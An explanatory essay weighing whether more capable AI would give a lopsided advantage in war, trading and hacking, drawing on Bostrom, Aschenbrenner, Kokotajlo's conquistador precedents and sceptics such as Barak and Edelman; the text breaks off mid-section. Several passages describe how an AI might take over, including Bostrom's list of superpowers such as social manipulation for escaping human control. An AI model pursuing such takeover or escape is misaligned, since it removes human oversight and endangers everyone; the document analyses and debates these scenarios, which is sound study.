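# Does more capable AI give a lopsided advantage in war, markets and cyber operations?

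## What the claim says and what would count as an advantage

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a much more capable system would give its holder an outsized advantage in military planning, financial trading and offensive hacking, all at about the same time. In war, a headquarters with such a system might compare hundreds of ways to cross a river in the time its opponent takes to compare three. In markets, a fund might read every company filing within seconds of publication and trade on it before other investors have finished reading. In cyber operations, a team might find unknown flaws in a rival's power-grid software faster than the rival's engineers can repair them.

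Most people accept that AI can help in war, markets and cyber operations, but they disagree about how much that help is worth, partly because "advantage" has several meanings.

### Four things people mean by "advantage"

Suppose two air forces each need 72 hours to plan a day of strikes. If AI cuts this to 24 hours for both, each has made an absolute gain because it plans faster than before, but neither has moved ahead of the other. If AI cuts it to 8 hours for one and 24 for the other, the faster one has also made a relative, or *asymmetric*, gain, which widens the gap between one actor and its rivals.

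The gap may or may not change who wins. An air force with only a week's supply of missiles gains little from faster planning, because it would just run out sooner. But faster planning might let an air force win a campaign it would otherwise have lost if its targets keep moving before its bombers arrive. Even that victory would fall far short of a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.

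People often cite evidence for one kind of advantage in arguments about another. An experiment in which officers plan faster with AI than without it measures an absolute gain, which by itself isn't enough to predict how a war between two armies with AI would go.

AI would mostly be an *advantage multiplier*, meaning that it would raise the effect of resources an actor already has rather than add a new resource, such as an extra division or a billion dollars of capital. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives the marine chronometer as a precedent. Its makers built it for commercial navigation, but once ships could determine their longitude precisely, European navies could reach nations that had until then been safe from them.

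The same paper gives a reason why a gap might suddenly matter. A planner's depth is the number of successive decisions whose consequences the planner can reliably work out, and a "trap" is a move that looks attractive to any planner below some minimum depth. For example, a supply route might look good for seven decisions and turn ruinous at the eighth. Improving from a depth of five to six makes no difference here, but improving from seven to eight lets one side avoid the trap and set it for an opponent who still sees only seven decisions ahead. Steady growth in computing power could then produce a jump in what a commander can do. The argument concerns the structure of planning problems and leaves open how many real campaigns contain such traps and how deep they are.

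Writers since Bostrom have used both stricter and looser standards for a "decisive" advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay, sets a more usable test. The actor must be able, alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly be willing to do so. Because of the willingness condition, something like a plague that spares a chosen few would not count as an advantage for a democracy, though it might for a terrorist group.

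What counts as a decisive advantage also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do that today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this to AI: a very advanced system might be decisive against competitors with only current AI, but not against those one step behind. On that reasoning, the size of the lead matters more than how capable the leading system is.

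### Why war, trading and hacking go together

War, markets and cyber operations are all contests against opponents who adapt. Enemy commanders, rival traders and network defenders change their behaviour when an opponent understands it, so a method that worked last month may fail this month. Much of the work in all three is also processing information: collecting reports, guessing what the other side knows, comparing options and acting before the information is out of date.

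A newer reason is that one system can now work in all three. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman play at the board game Go in 2016, could do nothing else. A general-purpose language model can draft an operations order, read a balance sheet and look for flaws in code. Pruet and colleagues observe that marked improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, and infer that if this continues, the group that first reaches one threshold will be the first to reach many. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls the end point a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he means machines with Nobel-level ability across many fields, and believes they could arrive within a year or two.

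That inference depends on *transfer*, which is performance learned on one task carrying over to another. For example, a model that learned to write software might then be able to find security holes in programs it has never seen. AlphaGo's skill did not transfer, and was of no use to an army officer. But abilities can also improve together without transfer, because developers train for each of them on ever larger computers. If that explains most of the pattern, an ability that nobody can easily practise, such as commanding a war, might lag well behind the rest. Pruet and colleagues allow for something like this in what they call "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in narrow areas. Their example is cyber security.

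The domains also differ in ways that matter for AI, including how often anyone gets to try. A trading firm may place thousands of bets a day. A trader who is right on 51 of every 100 even-money bets can expect 51 wins after 100 bets, which a coin-flipper would match or beat nearly half the time. After 10,000 independent bets, the trader can expect 5,100 wins and a substantial profit, and a coin-flipper would match or beat that score only about one time in forty. A state fights few wars, so it can't average out its luck, and a 51 per cent chance of winning a war leaves it almost as likely to lose as to win. Hacking is closer to trading in this respect. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software as often as money allows, and may need only one attempt to succeed.

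The three fields also differ in how quickly and clearly they give feedback. Code that breaks into a machine works or fails within seconds. A trade can take anywhere from seconds to years to show a profit or loss, and the result depends a good deal on luck. A war plan produces one result, late, and historians may still disagree about whether the plan caused it. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the last decade that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, will solve any challenge whose success people can measure, given enough computing power and data. Success is easy to measure in hacking, harder to measure in trading because of luck, and hardly measurable in war except in simulation.

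War also depends on physical force. It consumes fuel, shells and people, and planning can't replace them. Hacking needs very little of this unless the attacker wants to hold ground. Trading needs capital and a market that will accept the trader's orders, and a market, unlike a war, can be closed. Two participants discussed this in 2014 in the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars. The other answered that the world would sooner close its stock markets for good than tolerate such dominance by a single actor.

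### The nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

Strategists argued over a version of this question before AI existed. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and both the American and Soviet governments knew that this monopoly would not last.

Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) traces how American officers reasoned about preventive war. They believed that no complete defence existed against strategic bombers. This was a judgement about the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If stopping one dollar's worth of bombers takes ten dollars' worth of fighters and guns, buying defences is hopeless, and destroying the enemy's bombers on the ground starts to look like the only protection. General Orvil Anderson, commandant of the Air War College, drew this conclusion and publicly recommended a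 preventive war in 1950, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from the post. But the secretary of the navy had made a similar case in a speech that August, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises a chapter by Bostrom, counts the philosopher Bertrand Russell (at times) and the mathematician John von Neumann among the idea's supporters.

Dialogue Review assumes that a first strike would have destroyed the Soviet capacity to develop the bomb, but the American military expected less from an atomic attack. Its Harmon Report of 1949 examined atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities and estimated that they would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without appreciably affecting the public's will. It warned that the attacks might even unify the population and strengthen its will to fight. The American monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence was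 therefore an enormous asymmetric gain, possibly large enough to alter the course of a war, but by the planners' own estimates not large enough to end one.

People still disagree about this. One commenter on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, thought that the United States could have dominated the world if it had struck at once and quickly built more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a very large part of its territory, army and factories in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The Harmon Report supports the second view, though nobody can test what would have happened.

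The United States also chose not to try. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed nuclear weapons to an international agency. The plan failed when Stalin saw that the Soviet side would always be outvoted. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom explains the restraint by saying that people dislike staking everything on a gamble, that coalitions fear splitting from within, and that the human toll and political damage would have been huge. Bostrom thinks these restraints would be weaker for an AI acting for itself. They might also be weaker for a government that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

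The US nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its scientists had built with help from spies. The spread of a technology to rivals is called *diffusion*. The word also covers a technology's adoption across an organisation or economy, which can be slow even in the country that invented it. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on assimilation, and compared an army that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". AI can spread to rivals much faster than the bomb did, because some developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run if they have the necessary computers.

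### From Good to Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied the question to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined the first two truly intelligent machines appearing in America and Russia. He thought there should eventually be only one, under the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. Even if machine intelligence hit a ceiling, he expected it to transform scientific research and, in passing, "trading methods".

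The better-known paper, usually dated to 1965, is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). In it, Good argues that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but people who expect a decisive lead still rely on the argument because it explains how a small lead could grow into a large one.

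Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into a list of six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, for improving itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance
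- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest

Bostrom's list of superpowers plainly includes war planning and hacking. Trading fits less neatly. It is one way to get money, but much of a trader's profit comes from other traders, who can stop trading. Bostrom also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that was the best hacker in the world would not qualify on that basis alone.

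The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had argued that a modest increase in brain size gave humans dominion over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase in brain size that came before humans had no such effect, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. In the 2014 discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related doubt. He argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 1,000 times more productive would command the equivalent of a trillion dollars, but would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability, especially one that surprised most of the world, would lead to a decisive advantage. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

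### Where the positions part

Three broad positions have grown out of this history. Some people expect a decisive lead because they think AI that helps to build better AI could turn a small head start into dominance everywhere. One of them is the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes as saying that "a lead of mere months" could be enough. Others think chance, physical resources, slow adoption and rivals' own AI will keep any advantage small or brief. They include the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that extra skill counts for less the further ahead one has to plan. A third group expects AI to help the weaker side because they think cheap and widely available models will give small states, small firms and lone attackers abilities that only large organisations used to have.

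They disagree on these questions:

- Does skill at games, or at tasks with a clear score, transfer to real wars and markets, where the rules shift and opponents hide things?
- How much of the result in each domain depends on better thinking, and how much on ammunition, capital and luck?
- Does capability rise smoothly with computing power, or in jumps that leave rivals no time to respond?
- Does AI make attack cheaper relative to defence, and is the answer the same for a computer network as for a battlefield?
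- How quickly do rivals copy a lead, compared with how quickly its holder can put it to use?
- If someone did gain a decisive advantage, would they use it, and could others stop them first?

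## The case that a lead in AI would be decisive

People who expect a decisive lead seldom set out the whole argument in one place. In its strongest form, pieced together from several of them, it has five steps:

1. Capability gains arrive across many tasks at about the same time.
2. Developers can copy AI workers and run them faster than people, so a lead in quality becomes a lead in numbers and speed.
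3. Skilled thought is the main thing in short supply in planning, trading and hacking.
4. Gains in one field help to produce gains in the others, because money buys computing power and hacking yields intelligence.
5. A lead of a few months can therefore grow into one that rivals cannot close.

The conclusion depends on nearly all of these steps being true. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of being true and the steps were independent, they would all be true about one time in three. Someone who accepts the argument could fairly reply that the steps aren't independent, because an AI capable enough to make one of them true would also make the others more likely.

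Aschenbrenner (2024) makes the fullest version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published two months after OpenAI fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched it alongside a fund for investing in artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can), so he had a financial stake in his forecast. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* largely credits the essay with making decisive advantage a background assumption in AI policy.

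### Many abilities at once

Aschenbrenner supports the first step with trends. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as useful every year. That growth had led from GPT-2 in 2019, which could barely count to five, to GPT-4 in 2023, a single model that outscored most high-school students on American college entrance exams. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, to models that could do an AI researcher's job.

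He also expects the gains to be uneven. He thinks AI might code better than the best engineers while it still has blind spots elsewhere, and that by the time it reaches human level at its worst subject, it will be far past human level at the subjects that are easiest to train. This fits hacking well, but it gives less support to the idea that war planning and trading will improve on the same schedule. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online essay on which abilities matter most, raises the possibility that an AI that improved itself very quickly might never become a great strategist, because it would have to learn about people mostly without dealing with them. The essay's author thinks this is implausible but can't rule it out.

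Some of the best evidence of sudden gains comes from science. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the US Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares three AI results with earlier rates of progress. Entrants in a contest to predict protein shapes raised their accuracy on the hardest proteins from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, they would not have matched the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional ones, a speed-up that faster computers alone would not have delivered until around 2045. An AI search predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken about 160 years to find at the earlier pace of 2,500 a year, though laboratories have not yet made most of them.

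But specialists built each of these systems for one problem, with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. The results show that AI can leap decades ahead in many fields, but not whether a leap in one field brings a leap in another. Experiments test this by checking whether skill at strategy games carries over to real conflicts and markets.

### Copying the worker

An army has to spend years training each additional good planner, but Aschenbrenner points out that a developer can train an AI worker once and then copy it. He imagines 100 million automated researchers running at 10 or 100 times human speed, sharing what they learn and needing no onboarding.

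A small lead in model quality might produce an enormous lead in output, even though a rival can also run many copies of its slightly worse model. This could happen if one side's model can do a whole job alone while the other's still needs a person at some stage. If AI does 70 per cent of the work and people must do the other 30 per cent, the team can work at most 3.3 times as fast as people alone, however many copies of the model it runs. Once AI can do all of the work, that limit disappears.

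After that, the limit is computing power. Aschenbrenner guesses that a million times more research effort would make AI research only ten times faster, because all the researchers would have to share the same computers for their experiments.

Generous and colleagues compare the cost of finding new algorithms with mathematicians and with AI agents. In their example, six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for factoring large numbers, which would help to break codes. That idea costs about $1.4 million in salaries. They estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At those prices the agents are worth running even if each attempt has only a few millionths of the team's chance of success. They call this "scientific strip-mining" and conclude that strategic advantage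 may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful computing power.

The calculation assumes that the attempts differ from one another. If a model misunderstands a problem, a thousand copies of it will make the same mistake, and in war an enemy will look for that mistake. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025), the political scientist Weisiger expects an early military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated adversary could find and exploit. The relevant evidence is how much AI labour costs and how often it fails in real planning, trading and hacking work.

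### Whether thought is what runs short

Generous and colleagues' argument applies only to problems where checking an answer is easy. Their examples are codebreaking, shaped charges (explosives that focus their force to pierce armour) and ways of detecting submarines. Hacking also fits. The argument fits trading and war less well because feedback there is slower and less certain. A thousand invasion plans are little more useful than ten unless someone can tell which is best.

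*Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that the AI capability that matters most is real-world strategy, the skill of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. It calls an AI agent "strategically superhuman" if even the strongest human teams can't match it at this skill. It claims that AI won't threaten humanity's existence before agents reach human level at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. On this view, a model that proves theorems brilliantly but can't win a negotiation is less worrying than its test scores suggest.

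One reader objected that a clever agent on a laptop, with little money, would not get far. The author replied that the definition of a superhuman agent already includes resources, so an AI locked inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power. But if an agent counts as superhuman only once it has the means to beat the best human organisations, it is dangerous by definition, and this leaves open how much of its success would come from thinking and how much from the resources it was given. Another reader pointed out that people would have AI helpers too, which would make them harder to beat. The author accepted this, but expected AI agents to be able to use most of the same helpers.

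Companies that sell AI software to armed forces make some of the strongest claims about how much better thinking helps in war. They promise "decision advantage", meaning that a commander who buys the product will decide sooner and better than the enemy. Their income depends on armies believing this, so the phrase is better evidence of what armies want to buy than of what the software does. Trials in which officers plan with and without AI would be more informative, as would the records of AI-run funds and tests of AI at breaking into networks. Even a favourable trial would not show whether better plans decide wars.

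### Money, computers and secrets

In Bostrom's list of superpowers, hacking supplies stolen hardware and money, and business earnings pay for everything else, so an advantage in one area strengthens the others. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a reason why this effect might be much stronger with AI. (MAIM, or mutual assured AI malfunction, is that paper's term for states deterring one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.) If AI can do most work, the amount of AI a country can run matters to its economy the way the size of its workforce does now. Money would then buy labour in bulk. A fund that traded well could buy chips, run more AI hackers on them, and use research stolen from a competitor to improve its trading AI.

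Each step in this loop faces constraints. Aschenbrenner reports that by 2024 the largest AI projects were limited by electricity, land and permits rather than money. He estimated that the largest cluster of 2028 would need about 10 gigawatts, as much power as a small or medium-sized American state uses. An AI that made $50 billion on the markets in a month would still have to wait for power stations, though it might outbid some other buyers.

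Stealing secrets is faster, and Aschenbrenner is more worried about it than almost anyone. He thinks someone could explain the key algorithms behind a leading model in a one-hour call. A thief who took the trained model would have automated researchers without training any. But his example is China, which he expects to match the United States by stealing its algorithms unless American laboratories improve their security. Hacking can therefore close a gap at least as easily as it widens one, and the leader has more worth stealing. Trading returns will show how much money AI can add to the loop, and records of break-ins at AI companies will show who is stealing from whom.

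### From a few months' lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts this down to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, tank sights and reconnaissance.

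He then supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, two or three years would bring as much progress as 20 or 30 did before, so he thinks a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive as the coalition's.

Aschenbrenner's more famous claim, that a lead of "mere months" might be enough, depends on much faster progress. For six months to be worth 20 years, progress would have to run at 40 times the old rate. He makes this claim only for the case where AI speeds up AI research so much that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from vastly better ones. He adds that developers might do only one or two very large training runs in that period, each combining many improvements, so capability could jump instead of climbing steadily.

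The Gulf War is good evidence of how an army fares against weapons a generation ahead of its own. It is weaker evidence about a lead in AI, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A country two years ahead in AI might have designs for the next generation of weapons but few of the weapons themselves. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build them, but acknowledges that the robots might be a few years late. Weisiger accepts that an army unprepared for modern battle should not fight an elite one, but expects a smaller gap between an army with AGI and an advanced army without it, partly because less capable AI could give the second army many of the benefits of speed.

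Aschenbrenner says the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear deterrents. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage warheads before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that still launched. He points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, in which the defenders stopped a reported 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. The same rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let three through, and Weisiger thinks the risk of even one getting through would deter any rational government from attacking.

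Some AI companies have made similar claims about their own business. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. It also quotes Dario Amodei's suggestion that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Anthropic was trying to raise money, but its prediction was unusually specific, and it can be tested directly by measuring how long rivals take to match each leading model.

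### Kokotajlo's slower route

Aschenbrenner's version relies on very fast progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, tried to show that a decisive lead could also follow from a "soft takeoff", in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He has since withdrawn a central part of the argument, and *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is decisive strategic advantage) is his account of what it got right and wrong.

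The argument started from the claim that a 30-year technological lead has been enough for world domination at least since the Industrial Revolution. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required should shrink in proportion, to between about four months and three years. Technology companies often lead by that much. A company that kept its discoveries secret might keep its lead for a few years, because spies and leakers would have access to the secrets of one organisation rather than a whole economy, and would have much less time to pass them on.

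The mistake was to treat a lead in ideas as a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 ideas a year, so it is three years behind. Then the field speeds up tenfold, so that the rival gains 100 ideas a year, while the leader's private stock doubles to 60. The leader is further ahead in ideas, but the rival now needs only about seven months to catch up, and at this pace a lead would have to be three years long to be decisive. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars on a motorway slip road with a strong wind behind both, where the distance between them may grow a little while the time between them shrinks.

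The result depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project keeps its discoveries secret and uses only its own, the lead in time stays constant. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, which Kokotajlo thought more realistic, the lead in time collapses. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

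Kokotajlo still thought a decisive lead was possible. He guessed that a single company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. Paul Christiano, who had disagreed with him about companies, agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could take control from within, through lobbying and some "skullduggery".

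Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's fears have led them to different policies. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race. Kokotajlo is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lawfare has interviewed him about "AI 2040", a roadmap for delaying superintelligence through openness between the United States and China.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

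Kokotajlo also argues from history that an AI, or a small group with one, would not need more strength than the rest of the world combined to take over. His 2020 *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three cases where a tiny force beat much larger powers within a few years.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and a few cannons, and in 1521 he captured the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited its emperor to a meeting and kidnapped him. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops and sometimes faced enemies with more cannons, but by 1513 he had seized enough ports to dominate trade in the Indian Ocean.

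Kokotajlo concludes that the conquerors' weapons were better, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans also had strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI might need only a similar edge over its opponents. Aschenbrenner uses the same three cases, and Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

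The commenter Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Barnett cited histories by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond, and noted that smallpox killed the Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first added a caveat limiting the lesson to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading what he called "three giant history books".

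His best counterexample is Afonso, who succeeded without plague or civil war. But Afonso's goal was the most modest of the cases, since he wanted strategic ports and never tried to conquer whole empires.

The other objection is that the Spanish relied on local allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. One participant in a discussion of the precedents cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* to argue that rival local peoples were looking for allies against each other and against the strongest power nearby. Afterwards the Spanish ruled for years through local elites and existing systems of tribute. On this reading, much of the conquest was a local war that the Spanish joined and then took over.

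Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading the histories, treats the allies as part of his explanation. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so the conqueror can start small and never has to face everyone at once. This is a reasonable answer, but on this account the conquests show only that a small force with a modest edge can win where its opponents are divided and underestimate it. They are weak evidence about opponents who are already watching one another's AI projects and know the history of Cortés.

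Kokotajlo also chose famous successes. When someone asked him about failures, he estimated that six to twelve expeditions had wandered the Americas, found little and starved, and said Cortés and Pizarro both came close to the same end.

### Which weapons would need more than thought

A lead in AI could be decisive only through some means, such as a new weapon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* combines the possible means listed in a RAND paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd with those in *Situational Awareness*, and Weisiger describes the "wonder-weapons" that forecasters usually propose. The table sorts these and a few others by what they would need. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes the basic distinction between nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium, biological weapons, which need a laboratory, and cyberweapons, which need only a computer.

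| Pathway | Who describes it | What it needs besides thought and computers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that disables an enemy's forces | Weisiger; Aschenbrenner | A way in, which a network cut off from the internet may deny |
| Persuading generals, officials or voters | Aschenbrenner; *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* | People willing to listen |
| "Fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* | Access to the enemy's sensors or messages |
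| Out-thinking enemy commanders | Weisiger | Forces to carry out the plans |
| Seeing the whole battlefield, or finding hidden nuclear weapons | Weisiger; Aschenbrenner | Large numbers of sensors |
| Drone swarms | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*; Aschenbrenner | Factories, batteries and explosives |
| Near-complete missile defence | Aschenbrenner | Factories for interceptors |
| Biological weapons | *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*; Aschenbrenner | A laboratory and someone to work in it |
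| New weapons of mass destruction, or electromagnetic pulses that burn out electronics | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*; *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* | Laboratories, tests and special materials |
| Automated industry that outproduces every rival | Aschenbrenner | Robots, energy and raw materials |

Of the capabilities on the list, only cyberattack and persuasion come close to depending on thought alone, and fog-of-war machines come less close. Out-thinking enemy commanders makes the army a country already has more effective. Everything else on the list takes time to build. Weisiger adds that an enemy would concentrate its fire on any machine that was winning the war, so the owner would have to keep replacing it.

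Aschenbrenner's examples of how a lead of months could be decisive are hacking that shuts down an enemy's military, limited drone swarms and engineered diseases. Of these, only hacking needs neither a factory nor a laboratory. Weisiger agrees that cyber operations are the area where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But he notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

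Building also warns rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they stay secret. A government can threaten rivals with a capability it has revealed, and may never have to use it. But threatening to use a secret one, such as a way to exploit a hidden flaw in an enemy's command network, gives the enemy a chance to repair the flaw, so the government can benefit from it only by attacking.

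## The case that the gains are limited

Sceptics make two arguments against a decisive lead. People often confuse them, but either could be right without the other. The first is that past a certain distance into the future, extra intelligence stops improving a plan, because too much can happen that nobody could foresee. The second is that even where AI would help, armies and companies may need years or decades to reorganise around it.

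### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman made the argument about thinking in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They were responding to the fear that an AI with its own goals would escape human control and defeat humanity, whereas Aschenbrenner's worry is about China. But their reasoning also applies to anyone who hopes to win by out-planning an opponent.

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon somebody can check the work. A bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of stocks for the coming week serves a short-term goal, because a user can test it or see the result quickly. A strategy for raising a company's value over ten years serves a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess it until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to overtake people at many short-term tasks, including software engineering and hacking,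 but they expect much less from it at long-term ones.

Winning a war and the peace after it is about as long-term as a goal gets, but a reader could accept the whole essay and still expect AI to give whoever has it a large advantage in hacking.

One reason for the split is the way developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries a series of actions and gets a reward at the end if they worked. If each action has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the system has a 60 per cent chance of still being on a path that could earn a reward after 10 actions. After 100 actions the chance is 0.6 per cent, so the system almost never gets a reward to learn from. In a game, it can go back to an earlier position and try something else, which helped AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, but a country can't do this in a war.

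Some of the essay's evidence has aged. In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but language models now solve important open problems in mathematics, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Finding such a proof can take a very long chain of reasoning, but it is still a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, because other people can check the proof once it exists. One of their readers objected that science doesn't divide so neatly into short-term and long-term goals. Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture looks a lot like a long-term strategy, since nobody could be sure it was any use until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

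### An adviser or a chief executive

Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use AI for its biggest decisions. With an AI adviser, managers ask for simulations and suggestions, and the adviser has to explain each suggestion in terms they can follow, such as selling a product at a loss to win market share. The managers decide, then look at the results. With an AI chief executive, the company follows a long strategy that has no short explanation. Similarly, a chess program may give up its queen because it has calculated an answer to every sequence of replies, and its owner can only take the move on trust. A company with an AI chief executive would also have to act on trust, and would gain nothing unless it followed the strategy to the end.

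They see a use for AI as an adviser but little evidence for it as a chief executive, because chance keeps disrupting plans in business and politics. If a plan needs 20 steps to go as expected, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the whole plan works about one time in eight. A reader replied that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, while the sceptic has to rule out all of them. The logic is fair, but a government would still need a way to tell the good strategy from the bad ones before staking a war on it.

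The essay's main point is that people facing a powerful AI will have AI of their own for writing code, finding flaws and analysing data. Barak and Edelman therefore think the right comparison is between people with AI tools and an AI that sets its own long-term strategy. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

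Chess gives a reason for caution about this argument. Teams of one person and one program used to beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer adds anything.

The argument is also less reassuring when two countries compete. A cleverer strategist at the top may add little if both have equally good tools. But if only one has them, that country has better engineers and hackers by Barak and Edelman's own account, and it may not need a better strategy.

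### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their view with Swedish military test scores. For decades the armed forces tested the reasoning of nearly every man at about 18, and economists later matched the scores to careers. Men who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, better than roughly 80 per cent of people. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, better than roughly 88 per cent, and members of parliament about 0.7 above. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a large organisation, companies and voters would pick their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent.

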